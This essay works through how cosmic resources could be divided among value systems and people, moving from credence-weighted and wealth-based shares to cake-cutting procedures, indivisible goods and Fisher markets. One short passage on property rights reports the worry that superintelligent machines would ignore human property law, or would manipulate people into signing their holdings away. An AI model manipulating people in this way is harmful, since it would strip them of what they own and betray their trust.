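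Some digital minds might turn resources into wellbeing so efficiently that a simple utilitarian would give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare that outcome with a compromise in which such minds get 99.99 per cent and humans keep 0.01 per cent. On a total utilitarian view, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. By ordinary human values, it may be at least 90 per cent as good as the best outcome, because 0.01 per cent of an astronomical fortune still leaves people extremely rich. The 90 per cent figure assumes that the value of extra resources diminishes steeply. On Home's linear view in the three-view example, 0.01 per cent of both regions would be worth 0.01 points out of 100.

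### Credences, now and later

Jane can set shares for her money using only her own credences, so she does not need a list of claimants. A foundation would first have to choose between the credences of its director, its board and its donors. For resources that belong to everyone, the obvious candidate is the average credence of the whole population. This works like counting the adherents of each value system, except that people who are unsure can split their weight among several.

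Suppose Expansion's members make up half of the population, but have credence of only 0.8 in their own view and 0.1 in each of the others. Home's members, 30 per cent of the people, are certain. Preservation's have credence 0.6 in their own view and 0.4 in Home. The averages are

Expansion: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40,

Home: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.43,

Preservation: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.17.

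Home gets the largest share, although Expansion has far more members. If Expansion's members had claimed to be certain, Expansion would have kept its 50 per cent and Home's share would have fallen to 38. The rule therefore reduces a group's share when its members admit doubt. Because it averages over people, copying people also distorts the result.

Credences may also change after the division has begun. Suppose Jane has already given away half of her fortune in the ratio 60 to 40, so that deworming has received 30 per cent of the whole and soup kitchens 20 per cent. A new argument then reverses her credences. If she divides the remaining half 40/60, each cause ends up with 50 per cent of her fortune. If she wants her total giving to match her new credences, she must give only 10 per cent of the whole to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens. In the first case she lets her earlier gifts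 stand because they matched her credences at the time, whereas in the second she corrects for them as errors. She may be unable to correct them fully. If her credence in the deworming theory fell to 0.2, deworming would already have received 30 per cent of her fortune, and she could not get the excess back.

If a director divides Near and Far by credence and lets Home trade its part of Far for Expansion's part of Near, she also has to decide whether the trade stands when her credences change. If she can undo it, no trade is secure. Otherwise, her old credences continue to affect how the regions are divided.

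Jane might wait until her views settle. If her credences are coherent, her present credence in each theory equals the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, so waiting doesn't change the expected share of each cause. It makes the share uncertain, which lowers its expected value if returns diminish, but Jane may accept this loss to make a better-informed decision.

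### What people would think after reflection

Shares based on current opinions also reflect the pressures that shaped those opinions. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, when the US federal government was pressing the church to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. One way to try to remove such influences is to base each view's share on the support it would have if people were better informed and had thought for much longer.

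The proposal is politically easier to adopt while nobody knows the result. Bostrom and Shulman note that partisans who are confident they are right have reason to support an accurate and impartial method of inquiry. Expansion, Home and Preservation could therefore all agree to the proposal, each expecting to win converts.

Forethought gives reasons to expect that the shares might be spread across many value systems. People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, differences in values that matter little now may matter much more. Someone who values pleasure, for example, will want a very different life from someone who values satisfied preferences.

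Forethought also expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections with different starting points and methods. If the runs disagree, someone has to decide how to weight them before that person's share can be allocated. This gives great power to whoever designs the process or trains the advisers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest protecting digital minds by letting saved earlier versions approve or veto later changes to their values. This guards against manipulation, but it also lets their unreflective earlier selves reject what they have since learned.

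### Wealth, investment and first arrival

Basing shares on existing wealth and power requires neither a census nor a theory of reflection. The best argument for doing so is that powerful people may refuse anything else. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a version in which parties' weights depend on what each could obtain by bargaining, but find it close to "might makes right". This version also gives no guidance to people who want to help those with no bargaining power. And if people expect their holdings on some future date to determine their share of the universe, they have a strong incentive to seize what they can before then.

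*If stars were given out today* calculates how many stars people would get if the stars were divided in proportion to net worth, using figures from the end of 2024. If humanity can reach 2 × 10²¹ stars, each dollar of net worth would bring its owner about 4.4 million of them. If humanity settles only the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, a person would get one star for about every $4,500, and Elon Musk would get about 100 million for his $432 billion.

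Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels, which they consider plausible, though the grounds for each are weaker than for the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should get at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to it. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent, with broad distribution. The table converts these levels into reachable stars for a population of 8 billion, assuming people divide the 10 per cent equally.

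| Rule | Person with $1,000 | Person with $56,000 | Musk, with $432 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to net worth | 4.4 billion | 250 billion | 1.9 million trillion |
| Equal shares of everything | 250 billion | 250 billion | 250 billion |
| Equal shares of 10 per cent | 25 billion | 25 billion | 25 billion |
| A quadrillionth each | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |

Anyone with a net worth below about 56,000 dollars would get more under equal shares than under a division by net worth. The one-quadrillionth share would be two million stars, but a person with only 45 cents would get as many under a division by net worth.

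Investment is a narrower basis than wealth. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. The plan allots company profits and votes, not stars, though these could greatly affect who later controls the stars. Bostrom measures the plan's inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. He puts global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all US citizens would score about 0.96, because the other 95.8 per cent of humanity would own nothing. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan, although charities and national funds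 could buy shares for them. A project run by the United Nations might be fairer, but he doubts that those now in power would agree to it.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* instead gives each person an equal claim on the Sun's resources. People would pledge their claims directly to the large projects they wanted built, without waiting for a project to earn money and pay them. Each view's share would then follow from its supporters' choices.

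The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the scenario's epilogue distributes claims on space broadly but lets people sell them, so those who were rich before AGI can buy up other people's galaxies. The epilogue also reserves 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The essay argues that this prize is unlikely to restrain anyone who fears permanent poverty, and that people would probably game it. It compares the tradable claims to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse, most of which they sold cheaply to a few buyers. A thousand galaxies could support roughly a thousand times as many years of life as one, so on this argument a poor person who sells a claim gives up potential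 years of life as well as luxuries.

Current international law does not assign shares of space resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies, but the treaties do not explicitly regulate resource extraction, so resources could by default go to whoever reaches them first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized unowned resources in the Solar System could make a temporary technological lead permanent. Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements to supplement the treaty before that happens.

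Other writers doubt that any written claim to property would survive. In a remark reproduced in *Dos Capital*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares trusting superintelligent machines to honour human property law with waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. *On owning galaxies* adds that an advanced AI could respect the law and still talk people into signing everything away. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* would address the problem by requiring every spacecraft that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent guard that enforces property rights wherever it goes. Such a guard would enforce an unjust division as reliably as a just one, so the choice of shares matters more.

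*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes keeping that choice open for longer. People could assign everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a later contest or civic process, correcting mistakes between rounds. The essay also proposes banning people from selling, pledging or leasing out their shares, much as the law bans them from selling their organs. In the three-view example, a complete ban on transfers would block the exchange that benefited both Expansion and Home. A narrower ban could let people swap regions but not sell their part of the universe for goods on Earth.

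## Cutting procedures from fair-division theory

After the three groups agree on shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, someone still has to decide which parts of Near and Far each group receives. Mathematicians have devised procedures that can find better divisions than a uniform split of both regions by asking the parties a few questions about their values. The modern study of fair division began during the Second World War, when Hugo Steinhaus, a Polish mathematician in hiding from the Nazis, asked his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster how any number of people could share a cake.

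The cake stands for any good, such as land or broadcasting time, whose parts differ and which people can cut anywhere. It is represented by a line from 0 to 1. A piece is any finite collection of intervals, so it may lie in several places. Each party *i* has a valuation *v*ᵢ, which gives every piece a non-negative number. Valuations are additive, meaning that two pieces that do not overlap are together worth the sum of their values. No single point has any value, so a party can always cut a piece in whatever ratio of value it wants.

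The three-view example fits this model if Near takes up the first half of the line and Far the second. A group that valued an asteroid belt only if it received the whole belt would not fit, because its values would not be additive.

### Two standards of fairness

Let *C* be the whole cake, *X*ᵢ the piece that party *i* receives and *w*ᵢ its share. A division is proportional if every party values its own piece at no less than its share of the total:

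*v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≥ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*C*).

A division is envy-free if no party values another's piece above its own, after adjusting for their shares:

*v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ)/*w*ⱼ for every other party *j*.

With equal shares, proportionality requires that each of *n* parties get 1/*n* of the total, and envy-freeness requires that *v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ). A party envies another if, by its own values, the other's piece is worth more than its own, whether or not it feels resentment.

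An envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional. If party *i* envies nobody, then *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ) is at most (*w*ⱼ/*w*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) for every *j*. Adding these inequalities over all the parties gives *v*ᵢ(*C*) ≤ *v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢ, because the pieces make up the cake and the shares add up to 1. This rearranges to *v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≥ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*C*), which is the condition for proportionality. The argument fails if some of the cake is not allocated, since giving everyone nothing, for example, is envy-free but not proportional.

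For two parties the reverse is also true, because someone who has at least half must value the rest at half or less. With three parties it can fail. Suppose the three views are entitled to equal shares, and Home receives Near, Preservation receives 60 per cent of Far, and Expansion receives the other 40 per cent. Home values its piece at 80 points and the other two value theirs at 36, so each has more than a third by its own valuation. But Expansion values Preservation's piece at 54, more than its own.

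### One cuts, the other chooses

In the oldest procedure, which is for two parties with equal shares, one party cuts the cake into two pieces it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) says that Abraham and Lot use this method in Genesis to divide Canaan.

Suppose that only Expansion and Home have claims, and Expansion cuts. It can put all of Near and 44 per cent of Far in one piece and the remaining 56 per cent of Far in the other. Expansion values each piece at 50. Home values the first at 89 and the second at 11, so it takes the first. Neither group envies the other, but Home gets far more than half the total value by its own valuation, while Expansion gets only half by its own.

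Home gets the surplus because it chooses. Expansion has cut the resources into two pieces that it values equally, so it gets exactly 50 whichever piece Home takes. If the groups value the pieces differently, only the chooser can gain from the difference. When Home cuts instead, it might put 62.5 per cent of Near in one piece and everything else in the other. Expansion then takes the second piece, which is worth 94 to it, and Home gets 50.

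They could toss a coin to decide who cuts. Home would then average 69 points and Expansion 72. Both would do better if Home took Near and Expansion took Far, which would give them 80 and 90 points. Markets with assigned budgets can produce envy-free divisions that can't be changed to make both sides better off. For Jane, the asymmetry between cutter and chooser is harder to justify, because her credences don't determine which theory should cut.

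A cutter who knows the chooser's values can take the advantage for itself. Suppose Expansion makes one piece from 63 per cent of Near and the other from everything else. Home values the first piece at 50.4 points and the second at 49.6, so it takes the first and leaves Expansion with 94 points. This is risky if the cutter misjudges the chooser's values. If Home actually gave Near only 70 points, it would value the first piece at 44, take the second and leave Expansion with 6.

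An honest cutter avoids this risk and always gets half. An honest chooser gets at least half however the other party cuts, because two pieces worth 100 points together cannot both be worth less than 50. Honesty therefore guarantees a party at least half, but it does not guarantee any of the surplus.

### Proportional shares for any number

Banach and Knaster's procedure for dividing a cake among *n* parties, which Steinhaus published in 1948, is now called the last-diminisher method. The first party cuts a piece that it values at exactly 1/*n* of the cake. The others then examine the piece in turn. Anyone who thinks it is worth more than 1/*n* trims it to exactly 1/*n* and returns the trimmings to the cake. The last party to cut or trim takes the piece and leaves. Everyone else values that piece at 1/*n* or less, so they all think that at least (*n* − 1)/*n* of the cake remains for *n* −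 1 parties. They repeat the procedure until two are left, then one cuts the remaining cake in two and the other chooses a piece.

With equal shares, each of the three views is due 33.3 points. Expansion starts at the Near end and cuts a piece containing all of Near and 26 per cent of Far. This piece is worth far more than 33.3 points to Home, which trims it to 42 per cent of Near. Preservation values the trimmed piece at only 17 points, so it passes, and Home takes the piece, worth 33.3 points to it. Expansion then cuts the remainder into two pieces of equal value to it. Preservation takes the piece that contains the rest of Near, worth 51 points to it, and Expansion gets the other, 53 per cent of Far, worth 48 points to it.

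The division is proportional, but Home values Preservation's piece at 56. A party that leaves early has no say in how the others divide the rest, so it may end up envying one of them.

An honest party gets its proportional share even if all the others coordinate their lies. If another party leaves with a piece, the honest party must value that piece at 1/*n* or less, since otherwise it would have trimmed the piece.

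Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster method in 1984. With an even number of equal parties, each marks the point that halves the cake by its own values. The procedure cuts at the middle of these marks, and the parties whose marks lie to the left share the left side while the others share the right. Each party values its side at no less than half of the cake. The two groups then repeat the process on their own sides until each party is alone with a piece. (With an odd number, the parties mark the nearest possible split, such as 2 to 3 for five.)

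Researchers usually compare such methods by counting the questions each one asks in Robertson and Webb's model. A procedure may ask a party how much it values an interval, or where to cut so that an interval has a given value. The number of questions grows with *n*² for the last-diminisher method and with *n* log *n* for Even and Paz's. For 1,024 parties, that is roughly half a million questions versus ten thousand. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (Cseh and Fleiner, 2017) reports that Edmonds and Pruhs proved in 2011 that no proportional procedure can have a question count that grows more slowly than Even and Paz's.

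In *Divide-and-conquer*, Brams, Jones and Klamler (2010) studied methods of this kind that make only *n* − 1 cuts, and noted that the resulting division may be neither envy-free nor efficient.

### Removing envy among three

John Selfridge and John Conway independently found an envy-free procedure for three parties with equal shares. Applied to the three views, it works as follows.

1. Expansion cuts the cake into three pieces that it values equally.
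2. Home trims its favourite piece until it ties with its second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Preservation takes any of the three pieces. Home goes next and must take the trimmed piece if it is still there. Expansion takes the last piece.
4. Home or Preservation, whichever does not hold the trimmed piece, cuts the trimmings into three parts that it values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks a part first, Expansion picks second, and the cutter takes the third.

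Nobody is envious after the third step. Preservation chose first, Home has one of its two tied favourites, and Expansion has an untrimmed piece, which it values at least as highly as the others. When they share the trimmings, Expansion could envy only the holder of the trimmed piece, who picks before it. But even with all the trimmings, that party would have only one of the three equal pieces that Expansion cut at the start. Su's *Envy-free Cake Division* explains that this is why the procedure can finish. The procedure never takes more than five cuts.

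In the example, Home trims nearly all of Near from its favourite piece because it values the other two pieces at only 7 points each. Home gets the trimmed piece, and the three groups split the trimmings equally. The table compares this result with the last-diminisher result, using each group's own points.

| View | Last diminisher | Selfridge–Conway |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 47.9 | 36.6 |
| Home | 33.3 | 33.3 |
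| Preservation | 51.4 | 35.2 |

Avoiding envy has made two groups worse off and none better off. The figures would change if Home trimmed differently or if the groups swapped roles, but they show that an envy-free division can be inefficient. Home's members would have to decide whether they minded Preservation getting a better piece enough to prefer the envy-free division, which gives Home nothing extra.

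### Removing envy among many

The argument about the trimmings extends to larger groups. Suppose that a procedure has divided part of the cake without envy and that a residue *R* remains. Party *a* dominates party *b* if

*v*ₐ(*X*ₐ) − *v*ₐ(*X*_b) ≥ *v*ₐ(*R*).

Participant *a* dominates participant *b* if *a* would not envy *b* even if *b* received the entire residue. Once everyone outside some smaller group dominates everyone inside it, those outside can leave with their pieces, and the group can divide the residue in the same way.

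The hard part is creating domination quickly. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) describes a common step in which one party cuts the residue into *n* equal pieces, and that party and at least one other each receive a whole piece. With four parties, this at least halves the residue by the cutter's valuation. If the cutter's advantage over someone is a millionth of the residue, about 20 rounds will establish domination. An advantage of a trillionth may take 40, and the advantage can be arbitrarily small.

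Brams and Taylor (1995), in *An Envy-Free Cake Division Protocol*, gave the first envy-free procedure for any number of parties. It is finite, meaning that it always stops, but it is not bounded, because the number of questions depends on the parties' values as well as on how many parties there are. A mediator therefore could not say in advance how long it would take to divide a cake among four people.

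Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie removed this problem for four parties in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2015), using at most 203 cuts. Their *Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (2016) solved the general case. Its bound on the number of questions is a tower of six *n*'s, or *n*^(*n*^(*n*^(*n*^(*n*^*n*)))). For four parties, the top two levels equal 256, the top three equal a number with 155 digits, and three more levels remain.

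Few people understood the solution. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, recalls that other researchers found a counterexample to one subroutine, which Aziz and Mackenzie then revised. Psomas knows of no error in the revised version but admits not understanding it. Psomas also says no other bounded protocol for any number of parties had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

Progress came quickly in the autumn of 2026, all of it in preprints. In September, Ye and Bai reduced the bound to 2ⁿ times a power of *n*. When a party's advantage is tiny, Ye and Bai's procedure adds a little cake to the other piece so that the party will accept it in exchange, instead of repeatedly shrinking the residue. In October, Psomas published a slower procedure with a proof only a few pages long, having rejected some faster ones as "too complicated". Language models generated the first versions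 of the proofs, and Psomas checked every line.

*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) used random choices to reduce the expected number of questions to roughly *n*³⁰. In November, *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) reached a bound proportional to *n*⁶ log *n* without random choices. Aziz also released a formal proof of the main claim for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

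Any envy-free procedure for *n* claimants must, in some cases, ask at least on the order of *n*² questions. Ariel Procaccia proved this in 2009 for procedures that make no random choices, and Farhadi and Hajiaghayi extended it to those that do in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (2026). They showed that a procedure that always succeeds must, in some cases, ask at least *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions on average. With 8 billion claimants, that is about four billion questions per person, whereas Even and Paz's method would need about 33 rounds. Envy-free cutting is therefore practical for three value systems but not for dividing space directly among everyone alive.

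Two changes to the problem make bounded procedures impossible. Aziz notes that no finite procedure can guarantee an envy-free division among three or more parties if each must receive a single unbroken interval, which matters to a group that wants one connected territory. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that there is no uniform bound if three or more parties may regard parts of the cake as burdens, such as a polluted moon that a group would pay to avoid. In both cases an envy-free division may exist, but no bounded procedure is sure to find it.

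Like the proportional methods, envy-free protocols protect an honest party. The 2015 paper on four parties states that such a protocol guarantees an envy-free piece to any party that reports its real valuations. Others may still lie to capture the surplus, but they cannot make an honest party prefer someone else's piece.

### Unequal shares

The example's actual shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent require a further step. The simplest is cloning, which treats Expansion as five parties, Home as three and Preservation as two, each entitled to a tenth. A proportional procedure then gives each clone at least 10 points, so Expansion's clones get at least 50 between them.

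Cloning also extends envy-free procedures to unequal shares. Each of Expansion's five clones values its own piece at least as highly as any piece held by Home's three clones. Expansion therefore values its average piece at least as highly as Home's average piece, as envy-freeness with unequal shares requires.

Cloning can require many clones when the shares are not round numbers. Shares of 50.1, 29.9 and 20 per cent require 1,000. Cseh and Fleiner avoid this by handling the parties in batches. They write the shares as whole numbers of units that add up to *D*, which is 10 for the original shares. Each party marks the point that splits the cake as nearly in half as whole units allow. Moving from left to right, the procedure adds up the units of the parties whose marks it passes, and cuts at the mark where the total reaches half. The parties before the cut share the left side and those after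 it share the right. The party whose mark became the cut may keep some units on each side. The procedure then repeats on both sides.

The table gives upper limits on the number of questions for three parties. In the middle method, parties join one at a time, and each newcomer claims a fraction of every earlier party's piece.

| Shares | *D* | Cloning | One newcomer at a time | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
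| 50 / 30 / 20 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 50.1 / 29.9 / 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |

Cseh and Fleiner's limit is 2(*n* − 1) times log₂*D*, rounded up. They prove that no method's limit can grow more slowly than *n* log *D*. They also show how to handle irrational shares, which cloning cannot represent.

In the three-view example, Home marks its halfway point at 62.5 per cent of Near. Preservation marks its own after all of Near and 17 per cent of Far, and Expansion after all of Near and 44 per cent of Far. Home's three units and Preservation's two make five, half of the total, so the first cut falls at Preservation's mark. Expansion receives everything beyond the cut. Home and Preservation then divide the rest in the ratio 3 to 2 by the same method.

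| View | Share | Receives | Value to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 50% | 83.3% of Far | 75 |
| Home | 30% | 62.5% of Near | 50 |
| Preservation | 20% | 37.5% of Near, 16.7% of Far | 25 |

Every group gets more than its share, and all three do better than under a 50/30/20 split of each region. This division is also envy-free after adjusting for shares, although the method guarantees only proportionality. The parties may not receive unbroken territories because, as Cseh and Fleiner point out, a proportional division into single intervals may not exist when shares are unequal.

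### Goods that nobody can split

All these procedures assume that the parties can cut anywhere, but Mars may have to go entirely to one group. If two groups want it and there is nothing else to divide, one will get nothing. Fair-division theorists have therefore looked for weaker standards that allocations of indivisible goods can meet.

| View | Mars | Europa | Ceres | Vesta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
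| Home | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Preservation | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the groups take turns picking, starting with Home. Home takes Mars, Preservation takes Europa, Home takes Ceres and Preservation gets Vesta. By Preservation's values, its own bundle is worth 45 points and Home's is worth 55. Without Mars, Home's bundle would be worth only 5. The division is therefore envy-free up to one item (EF1), meaning that removing a single item from the other party's bundle would eliminate any envy.

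Taking turns always achieves this when values are additive. Preservation can match each item Home takes after its first with one that Preservation picked earlier and values at least as highly. Removing Home's first item therefore removes Preservation's envy.

EF1 guarantees little when one item matters far more than the rest. A stricter standard, EFX, requires envy to disappear no matter which item is removed from the envied bundle. The turn-taking division fails this test because Home's bundle without Ceres would still be worth 50 to Preservation, more than Preservation's own bundle. If Home takes only Mars and Preservation takes the other three bodies, neither envies the other.

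Quanta Magazine reported in December 2026 that EFX divisions do not always exist. In April, *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) had given a counterexample with three parties and eight items, but the parties' values in it are not additive. With additive values, EFX divisions always exist for two or three parties. Whether they always exist for four or more was still open in October, according to *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026), which also gives a case with four parties and nine items where no efficient division satisfies even somewhat relaxed versions of EFX.

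The maximin share is a different kind of standard, because it doesn't compare one party's bundle with another's. Each party imagines sorting all the items into *n* bundles and then receiving the worst one. Its maximin share is the value of that worst bundle when it sorts as well as it can:

MMSᵢ = max over all partitions (*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) of min over *j* of *v*ᵢ(*P*ⱼ).

Preservation would put Mars in one bundle and the other bodies in the second, so its maximin share is 50. Turn-taking gave it only 45. Home would make the same two bundles, and its maximin share is 40, so giving Mars to Home and the rest to Preservation gives each at least its maximin share.

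With three or more parties, it can be impossible to give everyone a full maximin share. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* that the best guarantee known for every number of parties is 7/9 of that share. For three parties, Feige and Grinberg (2026) put the best possible guarantee between 11/12 and 39/40 in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*. The two teams independently proved in November 2026 that the guaranteed fraction approaches 1 as the number of parties grows.

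Indivisibility matters less when there are many items of similar value. If three groups with equal shares took turns picking among billions of galaxies, none would envy another by more than the value it placed on a single galaxy. If they divided the Solar System this way, the single item could be Mars, and the envy could be large relative to a group's whole share.

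## Markets with assigned budgets

The three groups could also buy parts of Near and Far. A mediator gives each group tokens in proportion to its share, 50 to Expansion, 30 to Home and 20 to Preservation, and sets a price for each region. The tokens have no other use, so every group spends them all. The mediator raises a region's price if the groups ask for more of it than exists and lowers the price if part of it goes unsold. When everything sells and each group holds the best portion it can afford, the prices and portions form a competitive equilibrium. Irving Fisher introduced this kind of market in 1891 with a hydraulic analogy, and economists now call it a Fisher market (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, *Matching Markets*, 2021).

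Let *v*ᵢⱼ be the points that view *i* gives region *j*, and *p*ⱼ the region's price in tokens. A linear view gets the most from its budget by spending only on the regions with the most points per token, *v*ᵢⱼ/*p*ⱼ.

### Prices for Near and Far

The groups have 100 tokens between them, so the two prices must add up to 100. The table shows what each group would buy at three pairs of prices.

| Near / Far | Expansion | Home | Preservation | Total demand |
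|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 100% of Far | 60% of Near | 40% of Far | 60% of Near, 140% of Far |
| 30 / 70 | 71% of Far | 100% of Near | 67% of Near | 167% of Near, 71% of Far |
| 40 / 60 | 83% of Far | 75% of Near | any mix | can match supply |

Only the last pair of prices works. If Near costs more than 40, Preservation spends everything on Far, and Home's 30 tokens cannot buy all of Near. If Near costs less than 40, Home and Preservation both want it, and their combined 50 tokens are more than its price. At exactly 40, Preservation has no preference between the regions and can take whatever the others leave.

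| View | Tokens | Portion | Points per token | Value | Value under the simple split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 50 | 83.3% of Far | 1.5 | 75 | 50 |
| Home | 30 | 75% of Near | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Preservation | 20 | 25% of Near, 16.7% of Far | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Preservation gains nothing because its valuations, 40 and 60, match the prices. A token buys it one point wherever it spends, while Home gains because it values Near at twice the market price. A bidder's gain therefore depends on who else is bidding. If Home dropped out, Preservation could buy all of Near with its 20 tokens and get 40 points.

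Preservation also cannot do worse than it would under the simple split, because 20 per cent of each region costs 20 tokens whatever the prices, which is within its budget. The same holds for the other two views, so each is sure of at least its share of the total value.

### Efficiency and envy

Suppose another division were better for one group and worse for none. The group that gained would hold a portion that costs more than its budget, since otherwise it would have bought it. The others' new portions would cost at least what they spent before, because a cheaper portion of equal value would have left them tokens to buy more. The whole division would then cost more than 100 tokens, but the two regions together cost exactly 100. So no such division exists, and the market outcome is efficient.

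Prices also rule out share-adjusted envy. Home has one and a half times as many tokens as Preservation, so Preservation could afford two-thirds of Home's portion. That would be half of Near, which is worth 20 points to Preservation, the same as its own portion. Preservation could also afford two-fifths of Expansion's portion, again worth 20.

A private trade doesn't guarantee this. When Home swapped its part of Far for Expansion's half of Near, Home ended up with 80 per cent of Near. Two-thirds of that is worth 21.3 points to Preservation, whose own portion was unchanged and still worth only 20, so Preservation now envied Home.

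Cseh and Fleiner's method of batches, which gave the groups 75, 50 and 25 points, also produced a division that is efficient and free of envy. With Expansion's portion held fixed, Home can have anything from 62.5 to 75 per cent of Near without envy on either side. The market gives Home the full 75 per cent, which leaves Preservation with the least it can get in that range. Preservation's members could reasonably ask why they should accept market prices when another procedure is fair by the same standards and gives them a quarter more.

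### The product that the market maximises

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale supplied one answer in 1959. They proved that when valuations are linear, a division is a competitive equilibrium if and only if it maximises the product of the views' values, each raised to the power of its share:

*u*₁^(*w*₁) × *u*₂^(*w*₂) × … × *u*ₙ^(*w*ₙ).

Maximising the logarithm of the product, the sum of *w*ᵢ log *u*ᵢ, gives the same answer. This is surprising because, as *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) points out, the definition of equilibrium does not involve maximising such a sum. The table gives the product for several ways of dividing the two regions.

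| Division | Expansion / Home / Preservation | Share-weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness (one point worth the same to all) | 90 / 80 / 0 | 0 |
| Simple split | 50 / 30 / 20 | 35.71 |
| Batches | 75 / 50 / 25 | 53.31 |
| Private trade | 72 / 64 / 20 | 53.79 |
| Market | 75 / 60 / 20 | 53.85 |

The product is zero if any view gets nothing, so the division with the highest product must give something to every view with a positive share. The last three rows differ only slightly, and someone who did not already care about the product would see little reason in them to prefer the market.

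The proof considers moving a small part of a region from one view to another. Giving view *i* a little more of region *j* raises *w*ᵢ log *u*ᵢ at the rate *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢⱼ/*u*ᵢ. When the sum of these logarithmic terms is at its maximum, this rate must be the same for every view that holds part of the region and no higher for the others, or moving a small part would increase the sum. The shared rate is the region's price as a fraction of all the tokens. For Near, the rate is 0.3 × 80/60 = 0.4 for Home and 0.2 × 40/20 = 0.4 for Preservation, but only 0.07 for Expansion, which buys none. For Far, it is 0.6 for Expansion and Preservation and 0.1 for Home. The shared rates of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to the prices of 40 and 60 tokens.

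Writing the common rate as *p*ⱼ and rearranging gives *v*ᵢⱼ/*p*ⱼ = *u*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ for every region that view *i* holds, and *v*ᵢⱼ/*p*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ for the others. Each view therefore spends only where it gets the most points per token. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of region *j* that view *i* holds, its portion costs the sum of *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ over all regions, which equals its budget, *w*ᵢ.

The result also explains why nobody needs an exchange rate between views. If Home multiplies all its points by 1,000, the product for every possible division grows by the same factor, 1,000^0.3, so the same division still has the largest product. In the market, Home gets 1,000 times as many points per token from both regions, so it buys what it bought before. The same change would have given Home both regions when the foundation director maximised expected choiceworthiness.

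Xu and colleagues state that if a buyer splits into two with the same valuations and divides the budget between them, the two together receive what the single buyer would have received. Expansion therefore gains nothing by registering as two views, provided that the mediator splits its tokens instead of issuing more. They also state that the equilibrium prices and values are unique as long as every region has a willing buyer and every buyer wants something, so the mediator never has to choose between equilibria that favour different groups.

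According to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024), the equivalence holds for any budgets and for every valuation in which doubling a portion doubles its value. It can fail when returns diminish. If Home's value were the square root of its points, Home would still rank all portions as before, so it would buy the same 75 per cent of Near. But using the square root in the product would halve Home's exponent and give Home less. The market allocation depends on how each view values one region relative to another, not on how quickly its returns from resources in general diminish.

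The product also depends on the zero point of each scale, which here means receiving nothing. A bargaining theorist would instead measure each gain from a disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) uses this approach and finds the bargaining solution through a market with flexible budgets.

### Prices for every crumb

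Near and Far are each uniform, so two prices are enough. In a general cake, every crumb may be worth something different to each party. Dietrich Weller proved in 1985 that such a cake can still be divided and priced so that each party holds the best piece it can afford, for any number of parties with additive valuations and equal budgets. A cake therefore always has a division that is both efficient and envy-free, a combination that the Selfridge–Conway procedure did not achieve for the three views.

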